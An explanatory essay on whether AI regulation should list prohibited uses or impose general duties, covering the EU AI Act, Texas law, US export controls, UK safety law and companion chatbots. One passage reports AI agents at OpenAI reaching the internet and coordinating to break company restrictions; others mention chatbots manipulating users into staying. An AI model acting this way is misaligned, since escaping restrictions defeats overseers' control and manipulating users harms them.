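# Should AI regulation list prohibited uses or impose general duties?

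## What lists and general duties are

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) differ in how they define what they restrict. Suppose a legislator is worried about software that infers employees' emotions from their faces on video calls. The legislator can write a statute that bans that specific use, or one that requires every firm that makes or uses AI to prevent the harm it can reasonably foresee. Under the second approach, regulators and courts decide, when a case comes up, whether a firm selling such software fell short. The European Union took the first approach to this use. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans emotion inference in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons.

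A *list regime* is a law that applies only to uses, items or persons that it names or defines in advance. A *general duty* is an open obligation, such as the duty to take reasonable care, whose content regulators, courts and firms work out case by case. Negligence law is the familiar example, since no statute lists every careless act for which a driver or a surgeon may have to pay damages. The choice matters for AI because the technology changes within months and legislation usually takes years. In principle, a general duty covers new uses that a list can miss from the day they appear, but a firm may not know what the duty requires, and a regulator may never enforce it.

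### Scope and content

Lawyers have older terms for part of this choice, *rules* and *standards*. A rule fixes in advance what people must do, while a standard leaves much of that decision until after they act. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Lists resemble rules and general duties resemble standards, though the match is not exact. The American law professors Kaminski and Selbst partly support this comparison in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, where they write that "a ban is not a standard". They argue that a ban leaves little room for interpretation and that legislators decide what it covers, whereas a standard would hand much of the decision to agencies, courts or private bodies. This seems right for most of the Act's bans, though it perhaps makes the distinction slightly too sharp. Germany's federal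 network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, advises firms in *Prohibited practices* that the same bans require a case-by-case assessment.

The equation is flawed because any law has to settle both its *scope* (whom or what it covers) and its *content* (what the covered party must do). A legislator can specify one in detail and leave the other open.

Much of the writing on AI regulation considers only what a law should require. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places requirements on a spectrum from high-level principles ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") to specific rules, such as an order to test models for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. The right degree of specificity can differ between requirements and change over time. The paper takes its scope as given and covers only developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose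 systems. Whether a law should single out those developers is a separate decision, and a legislator could get it wrong while choosing the requirements well.

Crossing scope with content gives four combinations. The EU AI Act has a provision for each.

| | Specific content | Open content |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed scope** | Article 5: no AI systems that build facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images | Article 9: providers of high-risk systems must reduce risk to an acceptable level |
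| **Open scope** | Article 50: people must learn that they are dealing with an AI system, whatever it is for | Article 4: all providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy |

The disclosure duty in Article 50 is only partly open. It covers systems that interact directly with people, so the Act defines its scope by what a system does. But it applies to both a chatbot that gives tax advice and one that offers companionship, and nobody has to add a new trade or purpose to a list before the duty applies to it.

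Article 4 is open in both respects, and legislators have already weakened it. It originally required firms to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, reduced this to a duty to take supporting measures. According to the preamble, the change was made because a stringent obligation did not suit every type of firm and burdened smaller enterprises in particular.

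The same amendments also put an open-ended standard inside a ban. They added to Article 5 a prohibition on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the amended text, as marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), nobody may sell a system intended to produce such material. A general image generator is also banned if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that can be obtained without significant technical modification. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate when they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The maker of a general image tool therefore has to judge whether its filters are good enough, as it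 would under a general duty, even though the provision is in a list of bans.

### The structure of the EU AI Act

Kaminski and Selbst compare the core of the Act to a traffic light, in which red is Article 5, the list of prohibited practices. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine, including social scoring, predicting crime from personal profiles, and real-time facial recognition by police in public places (with exceptions). Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The amending regulation set a start date of 2 December 2026 for the ninth, on sexual images. Only new legislation can change Article 5.

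Yellow is the high-risk tier, which has two ways in. Annex I lists existing EU product laws on such things as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product under one of those laws, or is itself such a product, and if the law in question requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Annex III lists uses directly, in eight areas:

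- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential public and private services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and elections

Within each area, the annex names particular uses, such as software that sorts job applications. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add uses within the eight areas by *delegated act*, a measure that changes parts of an EU law without a full legislative procedure.

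Everything else is green. Lighter transparency duties, including the chatbot disclosure and the labelling of deepfakes, apply across the tiers. The Act imposes almost nothing outside these categories. The European Commission cites an estimate from the time of the original proposal that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

This design assumes that a system has a purpose, because the purpose decides the tier. ChatGPT, which had no single purpose to classify, came out while legislators were still negotiating, so they added a separate chapter for *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many different tasks. The chapter's scope relies on a *threshold*, a number that decides whether something is covered. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. A model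 with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower figure, 10^23 operations, or a hundredth as many, as the guide for whether a model that generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose at all.

Developers can estimate training compute before they begin, so a threshold gives them early notice. But compute is a proxy for what legislators care about, which is what the model can do, and better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less compute. Article 51 therefore directs the Commission to adjust the threshold when the state of the art requires it. It also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. This power to designate is a *catch-all power*, meaning a power to restrict something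 that is not on the list. Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, the provider's duties are again fairly open. The provider must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure the model's safety and security, and following a code of practice is one way to show that it has done so.

### Open duties inside a listed tier

The high-risk tier shows most clearly why "list or duty" is two questions, one about which products are covered and one about what firms must do. A firm that sells software for sorting job applications finds its product on a list, Annex III. Its duties then come largely from provisions such as the European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management.

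Article 9 requires the firm to manage risks throughout the system's life. The firm must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. It must also estimate the risks from intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", evaluate any further risks that appear in data gathered after sale, and adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures. The process covers only risks that the firm can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying information. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

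Article 9 sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. If the software ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men, the firm has to decide how large a gap is tolerable, how hard to look for one, and whether it can warn employers instead of paying for a costlier redesign. Neighbouring provisions also leave room for judgement. Kaminski and Selbst cite the requirements for an "appropriate level of accuracy" and for training data that is "sufficiently representative". Some duties in the tier are precise. Firms that use high-risk systems must normally keep the automatic logs for at least six months, and two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. But the demanding duties are standards. Private standards bodies should eventually fill in much of the detail through technical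 specifications.

Two failures are therefore possible. If a harmful use is missing from both annexes, Article 9 does not apply to it, however foreseeable the harm. If the use is listed, a firm may still do too little and claim that the remaining risk was acceptable. Adding uses to the annexes would fix only the first problem, and a stricter duty on listed uses would fix only the second. So it is a mistake to blame lists for a firm's weak risk assessment, or vague duties for a use that nobody classified.

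### The structure of US export controls

The United States restricts trade in AI hardware through a much older body of law, the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs. The regulations center on the Commerce Control List, which describes goods, software and technology by technical specification. An exporter checks its product against the list and considers the destination to find out whether it needs a licence. For advanced AI chips, the main entry in the Bureau's October 2023 version covered those with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, a score that combines a chip's speed with the numerical precision of its calculations. The entry set a lower score for chips that pack their performance into a small area.

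Export rules list parties as well as items. The Entity List names companies, institutes and individuals, and selling to them can require a licence even for goods that would otherwise need none. A separate set of end-use rules depends on what the buyer intends. An exporter who knows that a product will go into a missile or chemical weapons programme needs a licence even if the product is not on the Control List. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of such use, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by ignoring warning signs. The Commerce Department also has a catch-all power to inform a single company, in an *is-informed letter*, that a particular export now needs a licence.

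The EU's high-risk tier limits which systems are covered but leaves the content of the duties open. The American end-use rules leave the range of products open but specify what exporters must do, which is to get a licence or not ship. Both systems require firms to use judgement, but about different things. A seller of recruitment software knows that the EU law covers it and has to work out how much care is enough, while a chip exporter knows exactly what a covered sale requires and has to work out whether a particular sale is covered.

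### Two kinds of delay

Comparing how well lists and general duties keep up with AI requires measuring the delay in each. *List lag* is the time from when a harmful use or capability appears until a list covering it takes effect. *Enforcement lag* is the time from when a harm appears until a general duty is enforced against it.

A general duty to prevent foreseeable harm formally covers a new use on its first day, so a comparison based only on list lag would favor general duties by definition. But the duty may change little in practice until a regulator or court applies it to that use. Enforcement lag probably overstates how long the duty has no effect, because some firms will take precautions for fear of being the first case. List lag probably overstates the delay for lists too, since a firm may drop a product once a ban looks certain.

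Counting enforcement lag alone would make lists look better than they are. It leaves out the time spent writing them, and a ban can take effect before anyone can enforce it. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the prohibitions in Article 5 applied from 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026, eighteen months later. A fair comparison measures the time from when the harm appears to when each law affects what firms do.

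When a law lists the uses it covers but states their duties in general terms, the delays can add up. Recruitment software has been in Annex III since 2024. The duties attached to it were due to apply in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade federation for the leasing industry. The amending regulation attributes the difficulty partly to the late arrival of technical standards meant to show firms how to comply. Legislators had listed recruitment software in good time, but the details of the duties were not ready. An authority can begin to test whether a particular firm's remaining risk is acceptable only after December 2027.

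## The case for listing prohibited and high-risk uses

The original bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act did not have to wait for technical standards, unlike the duties on recruitment software, because a firm that may not sell a product does not need to work out how carefully to build it. Campaigners who want more bans value that simplicity. *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), a framework by the research group AI Now Institute and the advocacy organisations Accountable Tech and EPIC, calls for "bold, easily administrable, bright-line rules", which leave little doubt about which acts break them.

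AI Now Institute's *Bright-Line Rules That Restrict the Most Harmful AI Uses Wholesale* proposes eleven bans. Nobody could use AI for emotion detection, social scoring, predictive policing, the grooming and sexual exploitation of minors, or sexual and election deepfakes. Insurers could not use it to deny health claims, and public schools could not replace teachers with it. Nobody could sell data collected by monitoring workers to outside vendors, or use surveillance data to set prices or wages. It would also ban all military uses and any use that helps extract oil, gas or coal.

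Five arguments support listing prohibited and high-risk uses. They do not all come from the same people or favor the same list.

### Fair notice

A state should punish people only for acts they could have known were forbidden. If a statute names a forbidden use, a firm can know about it before building anything, but a duty of reasonable care may get its precise meaning only from the judgment that penalises the firm. Penalties, especially heavy ones, should therefore apply to conduct that the law has named.

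American courts apply a version of this principle to criminal statutes. In *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926), the Supreme Court held that an Oklahoma law was too vague to enforce. The law punished contractors on public works for paying less than the "current rate" of wages in the locality, and contractors could not tell which rate or which locality it meant. In his 1989 essay *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules*, Justice Antonin Scalia argued more broadly that people cannot predict how the law will treat them when judges decide by weighing all the circumstances, though he accepted that some questions would always need such weighing.

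A list gives firms notice only if its entries are clear, and some are not. The EU's ban on manipulation, as the National Law Review summarises it, covers subliminal or purposefully deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. A firm designing a companion chatbot that pleads with users not to log off would know that the ban exists, but not whether pleading impairs a decision "appreciably". AI Now's ban on setting prices with surveillance data is also unclear in places. It plainly covers a shop that tracks customers' movements and charges the anxious ones more, but it might or might not cover a supermarket's loyalty-card discounts. Entries like these give firms in borderline cases little more warning than a duty of care would.

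### Democratic choice

People object to some uses of AI however well a firm carries them out. A duty of care cannot forbid a use that a firm conducts carefully, so someone has to decide whether to forbid it outright. That decision depends on values about which citizens disagree. Legislators answer to voters for such choices more directly than regulators, judges or private standards bodies do, so they should name the forbidden uses themselves. AI Now argues that bright-line rules make it clear that the public decides "whether, in what contexts, and how" AI is used. The same argument applies to rules outside AI. In a 1992 *Harvard Law Review* survey of the debate over rules and standards, the constitutional lawyer Kathleen Sullivan gave four grounds for preferring rules: democracy, fairness, utility and liberty.

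AI Now's entry on fossil fuels is a good example. A system that helps a company find oil could be accurate, secure and free of bias, and would probably satisfy any ordinary duty of reasonable care. Testing the system would not resolve the objection, which is to the drilling itself.

People who agree on a briefly worded ban may disagree about what it covers. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, see an emerging consensus that prohibitions are essential, but they consider drawing the lines one of the greatest challenges for policymakers. Voters who want to keep AI out of the military may never have considered whether that includes translating documents or scheduling lorry repairs. If the legislature enacts a ban in such general terms, officials and courts will decide those cases instead of the public.

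### Cheap enforcement

Regulators usually have less money than the firms they supervise and know less about the products. To prove a breach of a duty of care, a regulator must establish what a careful firm would have done and show that the defendant did less. To enforce the EU's ban on emotion inference at work, it must show that the software infers emotions and that an employer uses it on staff, and address any claim of a medical or safety reason. A regulator should therefore catch more violations on the same budget with a list, although a list costs more to write in advance. The AI Now Institute and its partners complain that large technology companies favor "overly complex and hard-to-enforce regimes" and leave it to people already harmed to hold firms to account.

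A list of prohibited uses saves regulators the most work when it forbids acts that an inspector can observe. Many entries depend instead on an effect or an intention. Under the EU's manipulation ban, a regulator has to connect a technique to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made, and to actual or likely harm. The regulator need not prove that the firm intended this, because the ban covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. But proving the effect may still require expert evidence and data that only the firm holds.

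Texas built its list mainly around intent. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Other bans are narrower. A developer of image software breaks the ban on child sexual abuse material and illegal deepfakes only if producing, helping to produce or distributing them is its "sole intent", so an image generator with any other purpose is not covered. The ban on social scoring applies only to government bodies.

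Suppose recruitment software in Texas rejects women twice as often as equally qualified men. Under the statute, that disparity alone does not show intent to discriminate. The state's attorney general, who has almost exclusive power to enforce the law, would need more evidence, such as internal messages that reveal a plan. After a complaint through the office's website, the attorney general can demand "high-level" descriptions of the system's purpose, data and outputs, along with other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation. A firm that receives notice of a violation has 60 days to correct it. If it does so, documents the correction and changes its policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general cannot sue. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable, plus daily penalties if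 the violation continues.

Bans based on intent give firms fairer notice, while bans based on effect are easier to enforce. A firm can hardly break an intent-based ban by accident, but the regulator has to prove a state of mind. An effect-based ban also covers careless firms, but a firm may not learn that it has broken the law until the effect appears.

The Texas list also leaves out much of the harm that prompted it. The sponsor's statement, published by the Texas Legislature with the bill, cites testimony about AI systems that may "inadvertently" compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make mistakes that hurt consumers. According to *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, a December 2024 draft would have required developers, distributors and deployers to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and would have required impact assessments for high-risk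 systems. The final law requires neither. It presumes that defendants used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", although none of the chapter's bans mentions reasonable care. The phrase is probably left over from the earlier approach.

### Freedom for unlisted uses

In a free society people may do whatever the law does not forbid, and a list shows them what is forbidden. A firm can try a new product that falls outside the list without writing a risk assessment or persuading an official that the product is safe. Nor can officials punish a firm they dislike by stretching an open-ended duty. Legislators who value experiment should therefore restrict only the uses they name. Texas comes close to this position. Law360's *Unique Aspects Of Texas' Approach To AI Regulation* notes that the state does not define or regulate high-risk AI, and describes the law as leaving significant room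 for commercial innovation.

The AI Now Institute would reject this argument. Its 2023 framework requires companies to prove at each phase of a system's life that the system is not harmful, and its *AI Regulation* recommends independent testing from data collection to deployment. The institute wants to ban the worst uses and scrutinize everything else. Business-minded supporters of lists want regulation to stop at the bans, so the two groups could agree that a use belongs on the list and still disagree about how the law should treat unlisted uses.

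The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained the drawback of this freedom in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule generalises from a purpose, and the generalisation never fits the purpose exactly. A restaurant that bans dogs because they disturb diners turns away a quiet dog (the rule is *over-inclusive*) and admits a screaming child (it is *under-inclusive*). If the staff could make an exception whenever the rule failed to serve its purpose, they would be applying the purpose, and the rule would have no effect on their decisions.

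The EU's ban on emotion inference at work is both too broad and too narrow. It may stop an employee from using a tool they asked for that reads their facial expressions as they rehearse a speech. Yet it does not cover software that predicts from calendars and email traffic who is about to resign, which some workers would find just as intrusive. A narrow entry leaves close substitutes lawful, whether harmless or harmful, and firms can redesign products to take advantage of that. Schauer thought such errors worth accepting when the people who would otherwise judge each case are likely to make worse ones. Whether they are is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between regulators.

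### Firms that define their own duty

Somebody has to decide what an open duty requires. Firms know most about their own systems, write their own safety policies and help set industry standards, and they save money if the duty demands less. Over time, what counts as "reasonable" is therefore likely to drift towards whatever firms already do. A flat ban leaves them much less to decide. Jesse Lehrich, a co-founder of Accountable Tech, called it a fiction that AI is so complex and fast-changing that large technology companies should write their own rules. AI Now likewise urges legislators to resist weak federal standards that industry has written, especially those that would block stricter state laws.

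The companies' own promises offer some evidence for this. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says that Meta and OpenAI promised to stop development if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely, and that Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar contend that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. If they are right, firms do interpret their own commitments generously. But the promises were voluntary, and no court or regulator could enforce them as a general duty. They are evidence that firms are tempted to interpret commitments in their own favor, but not of how firms behave when an authority can overrule their interpretation.

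Firms can also press for narrow definitions and exemptions while legislators draft a list. The Texas ban on discrimination exempts insurers that are subject to certain other statutes, and treats a federally insured bank as compliant if it follows banking law. Both exemptions may be justified, since other regulators supervise those industries. But anyone can read them in the statute, whereas under a general duty, a firm's view of what counts as reasonable may stay private until somebody sues.

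This argument supports lists of bans more strongly than lists of high-risk uses. Annex III of the EU AI Act gives firms notice that they have duties, reflects a legislative choice about which uses deserve attention, and leaves most other uses alone. But a firm whose product falls under the annex still has to judge how much remaining risk is acceptable, and an authority that disagrees has to prove a failure of care.

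### Lists of capabilities

Legislators can also list prohibited capabilities, regardless of how a system is used. Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. As Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the bill would permanently ban systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

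The bill also lists six "precursor" characteristics, which it defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them. The characteristics include the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers, and "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

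A list of uses assumes that someone chooses the use, but nobody did in the case that the sponsors cite as their main evidence. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. A ban on particular applications would not have covered those agents, because no customer had applied them to anything harmful.

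The difficulty is the bill's wording. *Reason* points out that when the sponsors introduced the bill, they said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. By their own description, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already run. *Reason* allows that people could argue over whether a given speed-up counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. The bill's criminal penalties, up to 20 years in prison in some cases, also apply to reckless violations. An engineer who improves a coding assistant could face prosecution over whether it automates research, and the fair-notice argument is an objection to this kind of uncertainty.

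The sponsors' September statements do not address this objection, though they suggest a reply. Sanders and Casar believe that companies are already losing control of their systems, so they may welcome a ban that covers current models. When an interviewer asked Casar in November how a narrower ban on self-improving AI would work, he pointed back to this bill. But a ban that covers current models fits less easily with the rest of the bill, which would pause work on systems whose training took 10^25 operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and had set clear rules. Companies could then apply for charters to build and sell advanced AI. If the leading models already have a forbidden trait, a charter would presumably not make them lawful unless developers first removed it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar,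 would have the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But it is hard to see how a developer could remove a model's ability to automate AI research without making the model much worse at programming in general.

The Sanders bill's definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. The early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described a system that "exceeds" human ability. Under the second wording, this part of the ban would not cover a system that only equals people at most tasks. Several employees of AI companies support the bill, but it is unlikely to pass Congress. Some people who want stricter regulation also oppose it. Marcus (2026), in *The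 new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, backs a federal AI agency and perhaps a temporary pause, but thinks a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far.

### Evidence that would count against lists

Most of these arguments make testable predictions. The fair notice argument would be weaker if regulators and firms, given the same product descriptions, disagreed about whether a ban covers the products as often as they disagree about reasonable care. The enforcement argument would fail if authorities spent as much time and money proving a listed use as proving negligence, or if they rarely brought cases under the bans. It would also be weaker if firms replaced a banned product with a lawful one that did the same harm, because cheap cases against the old product would then achieve little.

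The claim that firms interpret general duties as requiring less of them would be much weaker if regulators regularly made firms spend more on safety than their own policies required. AI Now has particular reason to take such evidence seriously, because its framework begins by asking governments to enforce existing laws vigorously, and many of those laws are general. Supporters of lists who care most about freedom for unlisted uses should change their minds if firms delayed harmless products because they could not tell whether a vague entry on the list covered them.

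Evidence is less relevant to the democratic argument. Learning that a police force ran its system carefully will not change the mind of someone who believes the public should forbid predictive policing. But that person should be troubled if legislators leave officials to define the list's key terms.

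## The case for general duties

Supporters of general duties doubt that any state can keep a list up to date, and their best-known example is British factory law. For more than a century, Parliament had responded to each new danger at work with more rules. By 1970, Britain had nine main groups of safety statutes with nearly 500 sets of regulations under them, and about 1,000 people a year were still dying at work. That year the government asked Lord Robens, a former Labour minister who chaired the National Coal Board, to lead a review.

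*Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) closely follows the reasoning of the Robens Report, published in July 1972. The committee complained of "too much law of the wrong type". A typical factory regulation had recently taken five years to get from first draft to law, and one had taken fifteen. Meanwhile, industry was adopting new chemicals and processes, and the committee called keeping the rules current "an endless and increasingly hopeless task".

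Faster drafting would have solved only part of the problem. Only one in six accidents reported under the Factories Act involved a breach of a specific regulation. A general duty would not necessarily have prevented the others, since some may have been nobody's fault, but the rules concentrated on physical matters such as machine guards and ventilation, and neglected training and the way managers organised work. Robens also believed that detailed rules made managers and workers apathetic by leading them to see safety as the inspectors' job.

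Parliament responded with the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 imposes a similar duty to other people the business may affect. Section 2 also lists specific requirements, including safe machinery and adequate training, but these do not limit the general duty. According to Ashton, the drafters took the duties from existing common law, and the words "reasonably practicable" were a concession needed to get the duties into the Act.

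### What "reasonably practicable" means

The usual definition comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a fatal collapse in a mine roadway that had timber supports along only part of its length. The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avoid it, and may leave out a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

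*ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains to its inspectors how to apply the test of whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Suppose a warehouse buys self-driving forklifts. The firm first identifies the hazard, a forklift hitting a worker, and estimates how likely that is and how badly the worker would be hurt. It then compares its precautions with good practice, meaning the standards that HSE accepts as satisfying the law. If the case is complex, or the technology is too new for good practice to exist, the firm asks what else would reduce the risk, such as a second set of sensors.

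The law presumes that the firm will fit the sensors. Say they cost £150,000 and would prevent injuries that analysts value at £100,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject them. Under the British test the firm would probably still have to buy them, since £150,000 is hardly grossly disproportionate to £100,000. It could refuse if they cost £5 million. HSE gives no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but the ratio rises with the size of the risk. In HSE's own examples, which are extreme, a firm need not spend £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees, but it must spend that much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

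### New capabilities and models with no single use

A general duty applies to a new product without amendment. In a statement of its plans for 2026/27, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applies to AI because it sets goals without prescribing how to reach them, whatever technology an employer uses. Section 6 of the Act covers those who design, make or supply articles for use at work. The government confirmed that these articles include AI software in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. The supplier must do whatever testing is necessary for safety, but the Act does not specify which tests. A forklift maker that adds a language model to take spoken orders therefore owes this duty from the first sale.

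The law professor Lorna Woods and the former civil servant William Perrin wanted to apply this model to social media. In *Online harm reduction* (2019), they call a statutory duty of care "largely future-proof" and note that online services change their software almost continuously. Under their proposal, Parliament would give the regulator a non-exhaustive list of harms to focus on. The Online Safety Act Network, which Woods advises, credits the proposal with providing the framework for the UK's Online Safety Act 2023.

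General-purpose models strengthen the case for general duties, because a list can cover only the uses that regulators have identified. One model may write software, tutor a child and comfort someone after a bereavement, and its developer may learn of the third use only from customers. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023), a law-and-economics critique of the draft EU AI Act, argues that product-safety methods are a poor fit for such a versatile technology, because regulators would have to trace a vast range of harmful outputs back to their causes. The paper proposes regulating inputs instead, particularly data, so it supports the criticism of lists without endorsing a general duty.

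*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) objects to any law that expects people to list risks in advance. It argues that when people adapt to a system, harm arises from their interaction with it and is not a fixed property of the product. General duties face this problem too, because a duty to prevent foreseeable harm does not cover harm that nobody could have foreseen. Their advantage is that once the first injuries or complaints arrive, further harm is foreseeable and the firm must act, whereas under a list of prohibited uses it can wait for the legislature.

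### Knowledge inside the firm

According to HSE, the central principle of safety law is that those who create risks are best placed to control them. An AI developer sees its own test results, user complaints and records of failures long before a regulator does. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) think that fixed regulatory barriers are unrealistic for AI. *The Future of AI Regulation* summarises their view as being that AI is too varied and changes too fast to stay within fixed limits. They prefer *management-based regulation*, in which the state requires firms to find and manage their own risks and oversees how they do it. They accept that this approach protects people only if someone actually oversees the firms.

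A firm also cannot escape a general duty just by redesigning its product. If a law banned chatbots from sending messages that plead with users to come back, a developer could replace the messages with a points score that resets whenever a user misses a day. The ban would not cover the score, but a duty to prevent compulsive use would if the score caused such use.

The duty also changes with the evidence. HSE expects firms to review new safety methods from time to time. It presses for stronger controls when a hazard proves worse than people thought, and will accept weaker ones if the hazard proves smaller. Under the same approach, an AI content filter that was adequate in January could be inadequate by June because a much better one had become cheap.

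### Duties of loyalty and care

In *Against AI Half Measures* (2025), Hartzog, Richards and two other American privacy scholars reach a similar position by criticising four popular remedies as too weak: transparency, reducing bias, voluntary ethics and giving users more control. Removing bias from facial recognition, for instance, may only make it equally effective at surveilling everyone. They argue that audits and impact assessments are necessary, but that companies have routinely turned such procedures into box-checking that doesn't change their business models.

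The essay argues that legislators should impose duties on the substance of what firms do. A *duty of care* requires a firm to avoid harming people. A *duty of loyalty*, adapted from the law governing trustees and other fiduciaries, forbids a firm to exploit people's trust for its own gain. A travel assistant that steers users towards hotels that pay it commission may meet the first duty, because it injures nobody, but it breaches the second. For statutory wording, the essay recommends a 2023 Senate bill that would stop platforms from designing technology or processing personal data in a way that "substantially conflicts with the best interests of a person".

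Hartzog and colleagues argue that law can keep pace with technology, contrary to the common view. They point to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which has used old, general bans on unfair and deceptive practices against careless data security and misleading privacy policies. But they also say American privacy law has failed to stop companies from manipulating consumers, and the agency had those general powers at the time. So the example is stronger evidence that broadly worded laws remain usable as technology changes than that they protect people.

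The essay proposes combining a broad duty with specific rules, in what it calls the "loyalty two-step". Legislators first enact a general ban on serious conflicts with users' interests, as a backstop against new kinds of betrayal. Courts and legislators then add specific rules where the temptation to betray users is greatest. The essay also endorses the call by the AI Now Institute and its partners for bright-line rules, which would ban practices such as fully automated hiring and firing.

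### A companion app under each kind of law

Companion apps are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Suppose a developer whose users include teenagers plans a new version of one that remembers past conversations, speaks in a warm voice and messages users who have been away for a day.

If the developer works from a list, it looks up what each state requires. The law firm Davis Polk describes two of the laws. New York requires reminders that the user is not talking to a human, and reasonable measures to detect and address expressions of self-harm. California requires disclosure, a protocol for users in crisis, extra notices for known minors and reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Twelve states passed companion chatbot laws in 2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, and some require a reminder every three hours. The developer can add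 the reminders, write the protocol and set up the reports without having to reconsider the memory, the voice or the messages.

Under a duty of care, the developer would start with the users and what could happen to them. In *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, Nonnecke (2026) reports that nearly 30% of American teenagers use chatbots daily and that one in five use them to seek mental health advice. Nonnecke, who directs policy at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that human-like personas, simulated relationships, persuasive conversation and features that maximise engagement can all increase the risk to minors. The planned version has most of these. The developer should therefore foresee that some lonely teenagers will talk to the app for hours and stop seeing their friends. The crisis protocol would not help any who never mention self-harm.

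The developer would then look for precautions, such as stopping the app from messaging minors first, silencing it at night, or testing how it responds when a user says that they have nobody else. Switching off the messages takes almost no engineering work, but it may reduce subscriptions. A duty of care leaves room to argue about whether that lost income counts as a cost of the precaution when it comes from the dependence that the duty is meant to prevent. A duty of loyalty leaves much less room, because a firm could not use revenue to justify working against its users' interests. After launch, the developer would have to watch for signs of harm and repeat the process. Another conscientious developer might allow one message a day and believe, with some reason, that it had also done enough.

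California's legislators also considered a more open test. AB 1064, a 2025 bill described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, would have barred firms from offering minors a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Developers would have had to work out which designs might cause those harms. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and said he would build on the state's existing companion chatbot law instead.

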